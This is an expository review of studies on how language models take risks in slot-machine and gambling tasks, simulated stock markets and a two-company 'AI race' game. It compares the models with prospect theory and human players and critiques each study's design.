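The closest study tested GPT-4.1, the full-sized version of GPT-4.1-mini. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had it play three slot machines without telling it the odds. A win on any machine paid double the bet. Bets won 50% of the time on one machine, so they broke even on average, and 35% of the time on another. On the third, the chance of winning started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each consecutive loss, up to 80%.

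Dubedy also gave the model one of three roles, each with its own balance and instructions:

| Role | Starting balance | Instruction | Average rounds, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk | 1.1 |
| Middle-income | $500 | Grow steadily while managing risk | 7.8 |
| Poor | $50 | Take calculated risks to improve finances | 37.4 |

The count includes the round in which the model decided to stop, so the rich player made only 16 bets in 150 sessions.

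The rich player was told to avoid risk and the poor one to take it, so the instructions could explain the whole difference. The result therefore doesn't establish that GPT-4.1 becomes cautious when it has a lot to protect. The rich player also had not won its money, so it was wealthy without having a lead.

The third machine did make it possible to detect over-caution. If the chance of winning drops back to 40% after each win, a player who always bets the same amount loses on average about 10% of each bet. A patient player can bet very little until it has lost three times in a row, then bet more with at least a 55% chance of winning. The rich player stopped long before it could discover this, which was reasonable given its instructions and what it knew.

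Newer models are not steadily more cautious either. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compared four OpenAI models on 90 gambles. On the 30 involving gains, GPT-4.1 gambled most often, followed by GPT-3.5, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o gambled least. These rates don't show whether the models chose well, which depends on the odds.

### Betting too little at good odds

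Testing whether language models can be too cautious requires a game with favourable bets. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the Cambridge Gambling Task, a standard test in psychology. The player sees ten red and blue boxes, one of which hides a coin, then guesses the colour of that box and stakes a share of its points on the guess. Six to nine of the boxes are the same colour, so a player who picks that colour is right 60 to 90% of the time.

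The researchers tested five models and 120 people:

| Model | Typical stake | Total score compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | About 90% | Higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% | Higher |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | Mostly below 50% | About the same |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mostly below 30% | Lower |

All five models picked the more common colour almost every time, which people often failed to do. Gemini's low score must therefore come from the size of its bets. If the aim was to maximise points, Gemini was too cautious. GPT-4o probably was as well, since it guessed better than people did but scored no higher.

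People staked about a quarter of their points at six to four and much more as the odds improved, while the models adjusted their stakes less. Whether this was a mistake depends on the aim, as the next table shows. The table assumes that a correct guess wins the amount staked and a wrong one loses it.

| Boxes of the commoner colour | Average gain from staking 30% | Average gain from staking 90% | Stake for the fastest long-run growth |
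|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 18% | 20% |
| 7 | 12% | 36% | 40% |
| 8 | 18% | 54% | 60% |
| 9 | 24% | 72% | 80% |

Every bet on the more common colour is favourable, so a player gets the highest average score by always staking as much as possible. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came close to this by consistently staking 90%, and they had little reason to adjust.

The last column gives the best stakes for a player who carries its points from round to round and wants the fastest long-run growth. This player should adjust its stakes a great deal. If it kept staking 90% at six to four, its average balance would rise by 18% a round, but only because of a few very lucky runs. Its typical balance would shrink by about 40% a round, because each loss takes nine tenths of its points.

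GPT-4o's steady, moderate stakes were too small for the highest average score and varied too little with the odds for the fastest growth. Gemini raised its stakes noticeably when the odds were best but still bet less than the other models.

Language models can therefore play too safely or take too much risk. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro bet too little at good odds, while the company's later and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash often lost everything at bad odds. The Cambridge results don't show whether a lead makes a model more cautious, because Li and colleagues report stakes by the odds, not by whether the player was ahead.

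## Language models deciding what to do with a gain

A trader whose shares have risen can sell and keep the gain, or hold on and risk losing it. Prospect theory, the best-known theory of how people make this choice, predicts that they tend to play safe when ahead. Several research teams have tested whether language models do the same.

### Gains, losses and the reference point

According to prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge a result as a gain or a loss from a reference point, such as the price they paid for a share, rather than by how much money they end up with. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses. They also feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain.

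A later version of the theory turns this into a formula. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, give it with the median values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for people:

value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

Suppose a person can take £50 for certain or toss a coin for £100. The certain £50 has a value of 31.3 and the coin toss 0.5 × 57.5 = 28.8, so the person takes the £50. If the choice is between losing £50 for certain and tossing a coin to lose £100 or nothing, the values are −70.4 and −64.7, so the same person tosses the coin. (The full theory also distorts probabilities, which strengthens both preferences here.)

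Neither choice costs anything on average. But this person would also turn down a coin toss for £109, which is worth £54.50 on average. That is too cautious if the aim is to have the most money on average.

The reference point for measuring a gain can move. *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (Hashimoto, Takayanagi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an investor who buys a share at $300 and sees it rise to $400, then fall to $350. The share is now $50 above the purchase price but $50 below its peak, and the investor may act differently depending on which price matters more to them.

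### When selling a winner is a mistake

Investors tend to sell winning shares too early and hold losing ones too long, which economists call the disposition effect. Prospect theory offers an explanation, which is that investors avoid risk when a share is above its purchase price and gamble when it is below. The usual measure, according to *Corporate transparency and the disposition effect* (2026), is the proportion of gains that investors sell minus the proportion of losses they sell. If an investor has ten shares that are up and ten that are down, and sells three of the winners and one of the losers, the difference is 20 percentage points.

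The same review cites a study in which the effect was weaker when the investor's whole portfolio was ahead. People who are ahead overall may therefore be less eager to sell a single winning investment.

Apart from its effect on tax, the purchase price should not matter to an investor who wants the most money. Suppose a share has risen by 20% and will return another 6% on average next year, while cash will return 3%. An investor who sells the share to lock in the gain gives up 3% on average, which is too cautious. Selling is reasonable if the price has risen above what the share is worth, or if the share has become such a large part of the investor's savings that a fall would do serious harm. A researcher has to know what the share is worth to tell which case applies.

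### A market with a known price

In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) built markets in which the right price never changed. They used fourteen language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. Each market contained either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies each of two models.

Every agent started with 100 units of cash and four shares, and traded for 20 periods after three practice rounds. Cash earned 5% interest per period. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 per period with equal probability, and after the last period the researchers bought back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 equals one period's interest on 14 units of cash, so a share was worth 14 throughout, and the researchers told the agents this in the prompt.

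In each period the agents wrote their reasoning, forecast the price and placed orders. Ouyang and Sui counted an agent as selling if it offered to sell more shares than to buy. They counted it as having a gain if the last price was above the average price it had paid, treating the four starting shares as purchases at 14. The table shows how many percentage points a gain added to the chance of selling.

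| Adjusted for | Ignoring the agent's forecasts | Accounting for them |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between agents | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Differences between agents, rounds and markets | 3.9 | 3.3 |

An agent might sell a winner only because it expects the price to fall, so the forecasts matter. Ouyang and Sui still found an effect after accounting for them, but it was small. Based on the last figure, a gain changed about three decisions in a hundred.

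Some of those sales were probably correct. For an agent that had bought no extra shares, a "gain" meant that the price was above 14, so the share was overpriced. Accounting for forecasts doesn't fully solve this problem, because an agent that expects the price to stay the same should still sell at 16 and buy at 12. The average dividend is a 4.4% return on 16 and 5.8% on 12, while cash pays 5%.

A cleaner test would compare two copies of a model in the same market and period, with the same cash and the same number of shares. If one copy had paid 13 per share, the other had paid 17, and the price were now 15, both would have the same prospects. Only the purchase price could then explain a consistent difference in selling.

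The average also combines very different markets. When copies of DeepSeek V3 traded with each other, the price stayed almost exactly at 14, so they had hardly any gains to sell. Among copies of GPT-4o mini, the price was typically off by about ten units, and in a bubble that large, keeping an overpriced share is the expensive mistake.

### Selling near the peak

Hashimoto and colleagues let a language model choose only whether to buy or sell, while fixed rules set the price and size of each order. They placed up to five of these agents, running on Llama 3.1 8B, in a market of 1,000 traders. In one run, the five agents bought 2,023 times and sold 2,049 times overall, but when the price was at an all-time high, they bought 102 times and sold 291 times.

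The researchers then tested single decisions. The model had bought ten shares at 300 and had 30,000 in cash. The researchers drew a new price at random, up to about 65% higher or 39% lower, and asked the model for one order. They ran each situation 100 times.

| Situation | Sales by GPT-4o | Sales by Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, price at a new high | 97 | 86 |
| Gain, price below an earlier high | 85 | 87 |
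| Loss, price at a new low | 10 | 7 |
| Loss, price above an earlier low | 13 | 20 |

In every other case, the model bought more shares. GPT-4o sold gains a little less often when the price had slipped from a peak, as one would expect if it treated the peak as a second reference point. Qwen showed no such change.

The test exaggerates this apparently huge disposition effect because the model could not hold its shares, so even a slight preference for selling could lead to a sale almost every time. The prompt also asked the model to explain its emotions and to keep its portfolio balanced. The request for balance probably doesn't explain the sales of winners, since shares made up only 9 to 14% of the model's wealth in those cases, which if anything was a reason to buy.

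It is also unclear whether the sales were mistakes. The prompt did not state what the share was worth, and selling after a rise and buying after a fall is the right choice if prices are likely to return to their old level, whatever the model paid. Since the purchase price was always 300, the test can't separate a response to the model's own gain from a response to the change in price.

*Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) reports almost no disposition effect in four models, including GPT-4o. However, the baseline prompt described a rational investor who decides by expected values. A prompt describing an investor who finds losses especially painful increased the effect, but it remained far below the human level.

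The same change of prompt had a much larger effect on simple gambles. The weight on losses, which is 2.25 in the formula above, rose from 1.12 to 3.00. This means that to risk losing $100 on a coin flip, the models required a prize of about $112 before the change and about $300 after it.

### Agents that let gains slip

Agents on a working trading platform had a different problem, in that they often failed to keep their gains. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues examined 6,400 completed trades on a platform built by their own laboratory in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026). Most accounts used pretend money but live prices. In 43.2% of trades, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours. Of those trades, the agents closed about half at a loss and kept at least half of the best available gain in only 13.3%.

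The agents do not seem to have rushed to take small gains. But a typical trade lasted only about two hours in a sample from August, so some of the favourable moves may have come after the agent closed its position. Barton and colleagues calculated that a fixed rule of closing every trade at a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points. About 60% of that improvement came from preventing very large losses, and no exit rule they tried made the agents profitable.

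### Gains on paper and gains in hand

People also take different risks depending on whether a gain or loss is still on paper or has been settled in cash, which is called the realisation effect. In experiments by Alex Imas, people took more risk after a paper loss but less after a loss they had already paid. Later experiments found a similar difference for gains, provided the next gamble offered a small chance of a large win.

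Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for the effect in 25 language models. They wrote short gambling scenarios, each with one of 11 earlier results, and collected 54,450 responses. The models had to give a bet for the next session (1 to 1,000 Swiss francs) and a preferred level of slot machine risk (1 to 5).

Compared with breaking even on paper, unrealised gains raised the stated preference for risk but lowered the bet. Large unrealised losses raised both. Larger realised losses led to higher bets, although people in the earlier studies bet less after realised losses.

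The two answers about gains can be consistent, because a player can bet less while taking more risk. Suppose one machine doubles the bet half the time, and another pays ten times the bet 10% of the time. A 100-franc bet on the first has a standard deviation of 100 francs, while a 40-franc bet on the second has a standard deviation of 120 francs.

After a gain, the models stated bolder preferences but made more cautious bets, so neither answer alone can show whether a gain makes a model cautious. The results also combine 25 models, so different models may have produced the two effects.

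### A signal that did not control the bet

Walsh and Barkett then studied the internal activity of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They used 756 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the result was realised or still on paper. The average difference in activity between the two versions gave them a signal for "realised". In new pairs, this signal was stronger for the realised version 91% of the time, and 81% of the time when the prompt asked for a bet or an investment choice.

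To test whether the signal affected the model's choices, the researchers strengthened or weakened it while the model answered. The average bet rose by about 15 francs at one of the stronger settings and by about 12 when they weakened the signal, though the median change was zero in both cases. If the signal controlled betting, strengthening and weakening it should have moved the bets in opposite directions.

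Walsh and Barkett think the most likely explanation is that the model's activity contains information about whether a result is realised, but the model does not use it to choose a number. The number may depend more on the instructions or on a default answer.

I think the test may also have been too weak. When the researchers asked the model to label each scenario as realised or on paper, strengthening a closely related signal raised the share it labelled "realised" only from 14% to 20%. An intervention with so little effect on the label may be too weak to show whether the label matters for betting. The researchers also tried the intervention at only one layer of one model. Lee and colleagues reduced an older Gemma model's bets at the slot machine by removing a signal linked to large bets, so internal activity can affect betting in other cases.

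### The same odds in different words

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models a series of choices with the same odds but different stories. In each story, the safe option was worth half a point for certain, the middle option had a 50% chance of one point, and the riskiest had a 25% chance of two. All three average half a point. Payne described the result either as something to gain or as a loss to prevent. The table shows how often the models chose the safe option.

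| Story | Described as a loss | Described as a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8.0% | 88.8% |
| Border dispute | 25.2% | 67.5% |
| Border dispute, in French | 24.8% | 40.0% |
| Company merger | 65.6% | 62.4% |
| Trade-route dispute | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Career change | 87.2% | 41.6% |

The models' choices fit prospect theory in the championship game and the border dispute. The merger showed almost no effect, and the career story showed the reverse of what the theory predicts. Translating the border dispute into French made the models take more risks when there was something to gain.

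The two versions of the championship question call for different play, which weakens the championship result. In the "gain" version, the score is level with two minutes left, and the safe option is certain to put the team ahead. If nobody scores again, the safe option wins every time, while the others win 50% and 25% of the time. In the "loss" version, the team is 15 points behind, and the most any option can do is prevent the opponent from scoring two more, so none of them can win the game. The models' caution in the gain version was good play, and neither version tests a team that is already ahead.

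Payne also removed the stories and gave GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 the same choices in mathematical notation. The models called the options equally good in 396 of 400 answers. This is weaker evidence of rational judgement than it seems, because Payne stated in the prompt that value rose linearly with the result, which amounts to telling the models to be risk-neutral.

When Payne required the models to pick one option, they took the safe one in all 399 valid answers. The safe option was worth just as much on average, so this was not over-caution, and neither was the simulated bees' preference for the constant flower.

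### Imitation or a stable attitude

One explanation for these patterns is that the models imitate human text. Sports reports describe losing teams sending everyone forward to attack, investment advice recommends taking profits, and people who fear losing their jobs are told to find secure work. A model trained on such text may repeat the choice that usually goes with the story. The other explanation is that training gives a model a stable attitude to risk, which it applies regardless of the story.

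GPT-4o's results favour imitation as the explanation for its choices. It sold in 97 of 100 cases when an investment with a gain was at a new high, yet when the prompt described a rational investor, it showed almost no disposition effect (the tendency to sell winners more readily than losers). When Hartley and colleagues asked it what certain amount would be as good as each of several gambles, its answers were roughly risk-neutral. In Payne's championship story, it switched almost completely from the safest option to the boldest. A model with one fixed attitude to risk would not vary this much, although some of the changes may reflect differences in which choice was best.

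*Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used the St Petersburg game, in which a prize doubles with each coin toss until the coin lands on a chosen side. The average prize is infinite, but people will pay only a small sum to play. The models also named modest sums, but when the researchers changed the rules slightly, the models often switched to calculated answers that no longer resembled human ones.

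Ouyang and Sui doubt that imitation of text fully explains the models' behaviour. They point out that bubbles arise from many agents trading together, that the models behave differently from one another, and that changing the prompt shifts behaviour in the expected direction. I don't find this convincing, because a crowd of imitators could also create a bubble, and models trained on different text would imitate different things.

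Prompts can change how a model treats losses. In *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), simulated investors could change their trading style every ten days. In all four models tested, agents prompted with a loss-averse personality were more likely to stick with a style that was doing worse. A prompt to follow the crowd had a clear effect in only one model.

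Giving a model a more lasting attitude to risk may require further training. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that additional training reliably gave models a chosen attitude to risk, while prompts failed to. This may be compatible with evidence that prompts change models' choices, since a prompt can push choices in one direction without making them consistent. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik tested 20 models and found that reasoning models and conversational ones handled risk differently, which suggests that training affects how models handle risk.

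The two explanations can both be true, because a model could pick up a stable attitude from human text. Researchers could test whether the attitude is stable by presenting the same gambles as familiar stories, invented stories and plain numbers, and measuring how much average profit a model gives up for safety in each. A stable attitude should produce about the same figure each time. They could test where the disposition effect comes from by training two models that are identical except that one sees no text about investors taking profits or holding on to losses. If only the model trained on that text sold its winners too early, imitation would be the better explanation.

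## People and language models leading a race

A gambler or an investor can be ahead without an opponent, but the leader of a race may be overtaken and has to weigh that danger against the danger of going fast. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, designed a game around this choice, in which two players each run a company developing a new technology. Their study had people play it, and in August 2026 another study had language models play the same game. Both studies recorded who was ahead before each decision.

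### The rules of the race

In every round, both players choose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. A Safe choice moves the company forward by 1 step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. The players also earn a few points per round:

| Player's choice | Opponent chooses Safe | Opponent chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe therefore earns 1.4 points more than Safe, whatever the opponent does.

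The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and every later one, it has a 20% chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average and nobody knows which round will be the last. The player who has gone furthest wins 100 points, or 50 if the players tie.

The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the points from earlier rounds:

chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

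The maximum risk of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. Players who tied faced the same risk, but a player who lost the race kept the points from each round.

### What a leader should do

The table shows a player's average points for different numbers of Unsafe choices when the race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always chooses Safe.

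| Unsafe choices | Result | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tie | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| 1 | Win | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| 2 | Win | 109.3 | 96.9 | 89.4 |
| 9 | Win | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |

The first Unsafe choice is worth making at every level of risk, because it turns a tie into a win. After that, the player is sure of winning and gains very little from going faster. At a maximum risk of 90%, a second Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points to the chance of losing everything. The added risk loses the player about 11 points on average, while going faster gains about 1.4. At a maximum risk of 10%, the loss and the gain are nearly equal. They balance at about 11%, and above that a leader who is sure of winning should choose Safe.

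A leader is not always sure of winning, though. An opponent gains half a step in any round where it alone chooses Unsafe, so it can erase a half-step lead in one round. The next table gives the leader's average points if the ninth round is known to be the last and the maximum risk is 90%. It assumes the leader got ahead by choosing Unsafe once or twice while the opponent chose Safe.

| Leader's last choice | Half a step ahead, opponent chooses Safe | Half a step ahead, opponent chooses Unsafe | One step ahead, either choice |
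|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 99.4 | 54.0 | 89 |
| Unsafe | 89.4 | 89.1 | 79 |

A leader that is a full step ahead should choose Safe whatever the opponent does. A leader that is only half a step ahead should choose Unsafe if there is more than a 22% chance that the opponent will. In a real race, the leader doesn't know whether the round is the last and may be able to respond in a later one, so Safe is somewhat less dangerous than it appears in the table.

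A leader's caution is therefore often correct in this game, but it can be excessive when the lead is small and the opponent is likely to speed up. At a maximum risk of 10%, a leader half a step ahead in the last round should choose Unsafe in any case, because it has no downside and rules out a tie.

A player can even score more by staying behind. When the maximum risk is 90% and the opponent always chooses Unsafe, a player who does the same ties and averages 6.8 points over nine rounds. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on finishes half a step behind, faces no setback and keeps 16.6 points. At a maximum risk of 60%, always choosing Unsafe is better and averages 27.2 points.

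### How people played

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Each point was worth two pence, so the prize for winning was £2.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between six gambles, to predict how often those people chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at a maximum risk of 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, where the figure was 64.0%.

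These rates are high for the riskiest version. A winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time at a maximum risk of 90% would lose everything about half the time.

The finding about leaders comes from an exploratory analysis, not planned in advance, of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. It estimates how the odds of an Unsafe choice depended on the previous round and on the distance between the players. In the fullest version, each extra step of lead had a coefficient of −0.296 (p = 0.048), which would lower a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 43%.

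However, this coefficient applies only when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. For other situations, one has to add the coefficients for how the lead combines with the players' last choices:

| Choices in the previous round | Combined coefficient for one more step of lead | Chance of choosing Unsafe, if otherwise 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.296 | 43% |
| Only the opponent Unsafe | −0.078 | 48% |
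| Only the player Unsafe | +0.170 | 54% |
| Both Unsafe | +0.205 | 55% |

The last three rows are sums of separate estimates and are quite uncertain, but they show no sign that leaders generally became more cautious. The coefficient that separates players who had just chosen Unsafe from the others was +0.466 (p = 0.011), which is statistically clearer than the coefficient for the lead itself.

The result also depends on which other factors the analysis includes. Without the player's first-round choice, the coefficient after two Safe choices is −0.238 and no longer significant. A simpler version that estimates one effect of the lead for all situations gives +0.106, also not significant. A different type of regression gives −0.286, which narrowly misses significance. Leaders may be somewhat more careful after a round in which nobody took a risk. The evidence supports this claim better than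 Fernández Domingos and Han's broader conclusion that being ahead reduces Unsafe choices and falling behind increases them.

The opponent's last choice was a much more consistent predictor. In the fullest version, its coefficient was 0.607, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

Players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so leaders may be bolder players to begin with, and this selection effect could hide some of the caution that comes with leading. Winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Accounting for the first-round choice moved the estimate for leaders from −0.238 to −0.296, in the direction expected if leaders were disproportionately bold. But a single choice is a crude measure of boldness, and the researchers accept that their analysis shows associations, not causes.

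We also can't tell whether the leaders chose well, because the estimates combine all three levels of risk. Choosing Safe can save ten points at one level and risk losing half the prize at another.

Earlier research on people somewhat supports the idea that leaders take less risk. Weightlifters have to announce the weight they will attempt, so researchers can measure how risky each attempt is. *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments* reports that athletes took more risk the further they were from first place, down to about sixth, then less towards the bottom. Athletes near the top also underperformed, so a safer choice did not guarantee a good result.

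Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied a simpler contest in which two people each chose between a safe and a risky strategy. They showed that the best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' risky strategies tend to succeed together. A leader can protect its lead by copying its opponent if the risky strategies always succeed or fail together, but copying may let the opponent catch up if their outcomes are independent. The people in their experiment mostly chose as the theory predicted. In the race game, an Unsafe choice always gains the same distance, so a leader can keep its lead by copying its opponent's Unsafe choice, but doing so raises its risk of a setback.

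### Language models in first and last place

The language-model study compared the choices that two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, made at different positions in a race. Copies of the same model raced each other in groups of three to five. The researchers ran 180 races with a neutral prompt. In other races, they gave the companies' executives a persona, a sentence describing their attitude to risk. The table shows how often each model chose Unsafe, with the six persona levels combined into three pairs.

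| Persona | GPT-5-nano, leading | GPT-5-nano, last | GPT-5.4-nano, leading | GPT-5.4-nano, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 33.1% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| Cautious | 5.9% | 12.1% | 3.3% | 0% (9 decisions) |
| Moderate | 40.7% | 32.8% | 95.7% | 91.4% |
| Risk-loving | 63.2% | 50.2% | 99.3% | 100% (18 decisions) |

Without a persona, GPT-5-nano took fewer risks when it was leading than when it was last, but it did the opposite when given a risk-loving persona. GPT-5.4-nano's choices barely depended on its position.

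The researchers think the reversal is probably a selection effect, because companies that often choose Unsafe move faster and so tend to be in the lead. This explanation requires lasting differences between the companies. If every copy had the same chance of choosing Unsafe in each round, the leader would be ahead only by luck and would be no more likely than the others to choose Unsafe next. Lasting differences are plausible because the table combines neighbouring persona levels and a copy may tend to repeat its earlier choices. The researchers did not test the explanation by comparing leading and trailing companies with the same history of choices.

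A further problem is that the researchers counted a company as leading even if it was tied for first place, but as last only if it was behind all the others. In races of three to five companies, at most a third can lead alone. Yet 54% of GPT-5-nano's decisions without a persona, and 61% of GPT-5.4-nano's, count as decisions by leaders, so many of these leaders were only tied for first and had no lead to protect.

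Ties can also create a false pattern. If all the companies in a race always choose Safe, or all always choose Unsafe, they stay tied, and the race adds only that choice by "leaders" to the data. This could make leaders look cautious when a model mostly plays Safe and bold when it mostly plays Unsafe. GPT-5-nano's results fit this pattern, since its leaders looked cautious without a persona and bold with a risk-loving one. Ties don't explain every row, since GPT-5.4-nano mostly chose Unsafe without a persona but did so slightly less often when leading. Still, the 13-point difference for GPT-5-nano is weak evidence that a lead made it more careful.

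GPT-5.4-nano's behaviour is easier to judge because it hardly changed with the level of risk. Without a persona, it chose Unsafe between 80% and 89% of the time at every level in these races of three to five. A winner that did this at a maximum risk of 90% would lose everything about three times in four. A company with a secure lead should play very differently at a maximum risk of 10% than at 90%, so a model that plays the same way at both is probably taking too much risk at 90%.

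A better test would assign the lead at random. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) did something similar in a different game. Eight models each chose one of four ways to give points to themselves and a rival. The researchers then told each model that it was ahead or behind, by a small or large margin, and let it change its choice. Every model received all four messages, so the models told they were ahead were no bolder or more skilful than those told they were behind.

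In one version of that game, the options that gave a model more points also reduced its lead over the rival. This tests whether a model will give up points to stay ahead, but not whether it becomes cautious, because no option involved a gamble. In the race game, researchers could give one randomly chosen company a full-step head start and compare its choices with those of an identical company that started level.

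### The other models

The study also ran two-player races with five larger or newer models, three from Google's Gemini family and two from Anthropic, but it did not report how often these models chose Unsafe when ahead and when behind. Over the first five rounds, the Unsafe rates were:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
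| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

In these races, the gap between the players accounted for 44% of the predictive weight for GPT-5-nano's next choice, 14% for people's and 4% for Claude Sonnet 5's. These figures don't show whether a lead made a player choose more safely or more boldly.

Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe on almost every decision when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Two copies that play this way stay level, so neither has a lead to respond to. The gap between the copies did not predict the model's choices, but this doesn't mean that the model ignores a lead.

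Always choosing Safe works quite well when both players do it. Over nine rounds, they average 59 points each. Two players who always choose Unsafe average 61 each at a maximum risk of 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. An opponent who plays differently could easily beat a player who always chooses Safe, because a single Unsafe choice is enough to overtake them.

### How personas affect leaders

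Personas changed the models' play far more than race position did. Moving from the most cautious persona to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50.5 percentage points for GPT-5-nano and by 98.2 for GPT-5.4-nano. The increase was between 61 and 98 points for the five other models tested this way, including both Claude models. Only the two nano models have results for personas and race position together.

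People's attitude to risk had almost no correlation with how they played the race (−0.015). This is not a fair comparison with models, because a person's attitude was measured once before the game, while a model received its persona in the prompt for every race, so the persona works more like an instruction than a personality. Dubedy found a similarly large persona effect when GPT-4.1 played the slot machines, with an average risk score of 17.5 in the rich role and 63.4 in the poor one.

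This makes it harder to call a leader's choices mistakes. If the aim is to score the most points on average, a secure leader with a risk-loving persona takes excess risk whenever it chooses Unsafe at a maximum risk of 60% or 90%. But the researchers told the model that its executive liked risk, so it may have been following its instructions. GPT-5.4-nano almost always chose Safe when given a cautious persona, so its usual risk-taking doesn't mean it can't play safely.

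A persona can also influence choices it should not affect. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that changing a simulated user's attitude to risk could change which colour of phone case a model chose. Five models still showed noticeable shifts of this kind in 38 to 76% of test cases, depending on the model, when the prompt included a statement that the user had no preference about the unrelated choice. In simulated investment decisions, irrelevant colour labels on fund brochures changed the measured effect of the risk persona by 25.5 percentage points.

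A risk persona in the race game may therefore change how the model responds to its rivals or its position, as well as its willingness to accept a setback. The size of the effect could also depend on incidental details of the prompt. Comparing leaders with and without a persona doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Whether the models understood the race

A model can only protect a lead sensibly if it knows that it has one and can work out what another Unsafe choice would cost. The researchers tested this with 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model from Alibaba:

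| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the points for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97.4% |
| Score a finished race | 53.3% |
| Work out the current position from earlier rounds | 37.0% |
| Update the position after another round | 22.2% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 16.7% |

Qwen got the rules almost entirely right but usually failed to apply them over several rounds. If it chose Safe while leading, that would not show it was protecting its lead, because it might not have worked out that it was ahead. It also rarely managed the kind of calculation that shows why a secure leader should slow down.

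The study reports this test only for Qwen, which was not among the models compared by race position. GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano may understand the race much better than Qwen does, but the study doesn't report the same test for them. GPT-5.4-nano's failure to respond to the level of risk could therefore come from preferring speed or from not working out what it could lose by going faster.

Help with the arithmetic had mixed results. When the researchers showed Qwen a verified calculation, its accuracy on the test rose from 52.1% to 75.6%. In a separate set of 60 races, they gave half of the players a card listing the points, progress and added risk from each choice. Those players chose Unsafe 60.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the others, but averaged slightly fewer points (42.2 versus 42.8). The difference in Unsafe choices could be due to chance, since the margins of error overlap.

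Qwen's choices also changed when the researchers kept the rules the same but described the race through eight different stories. With the technology story, Qwen never chose Unsafe at any level of risk, while with others it did so up to about a third of the time. A leader that plays cautiously in one story might therefore not do so in another, even with the same lead and odds.
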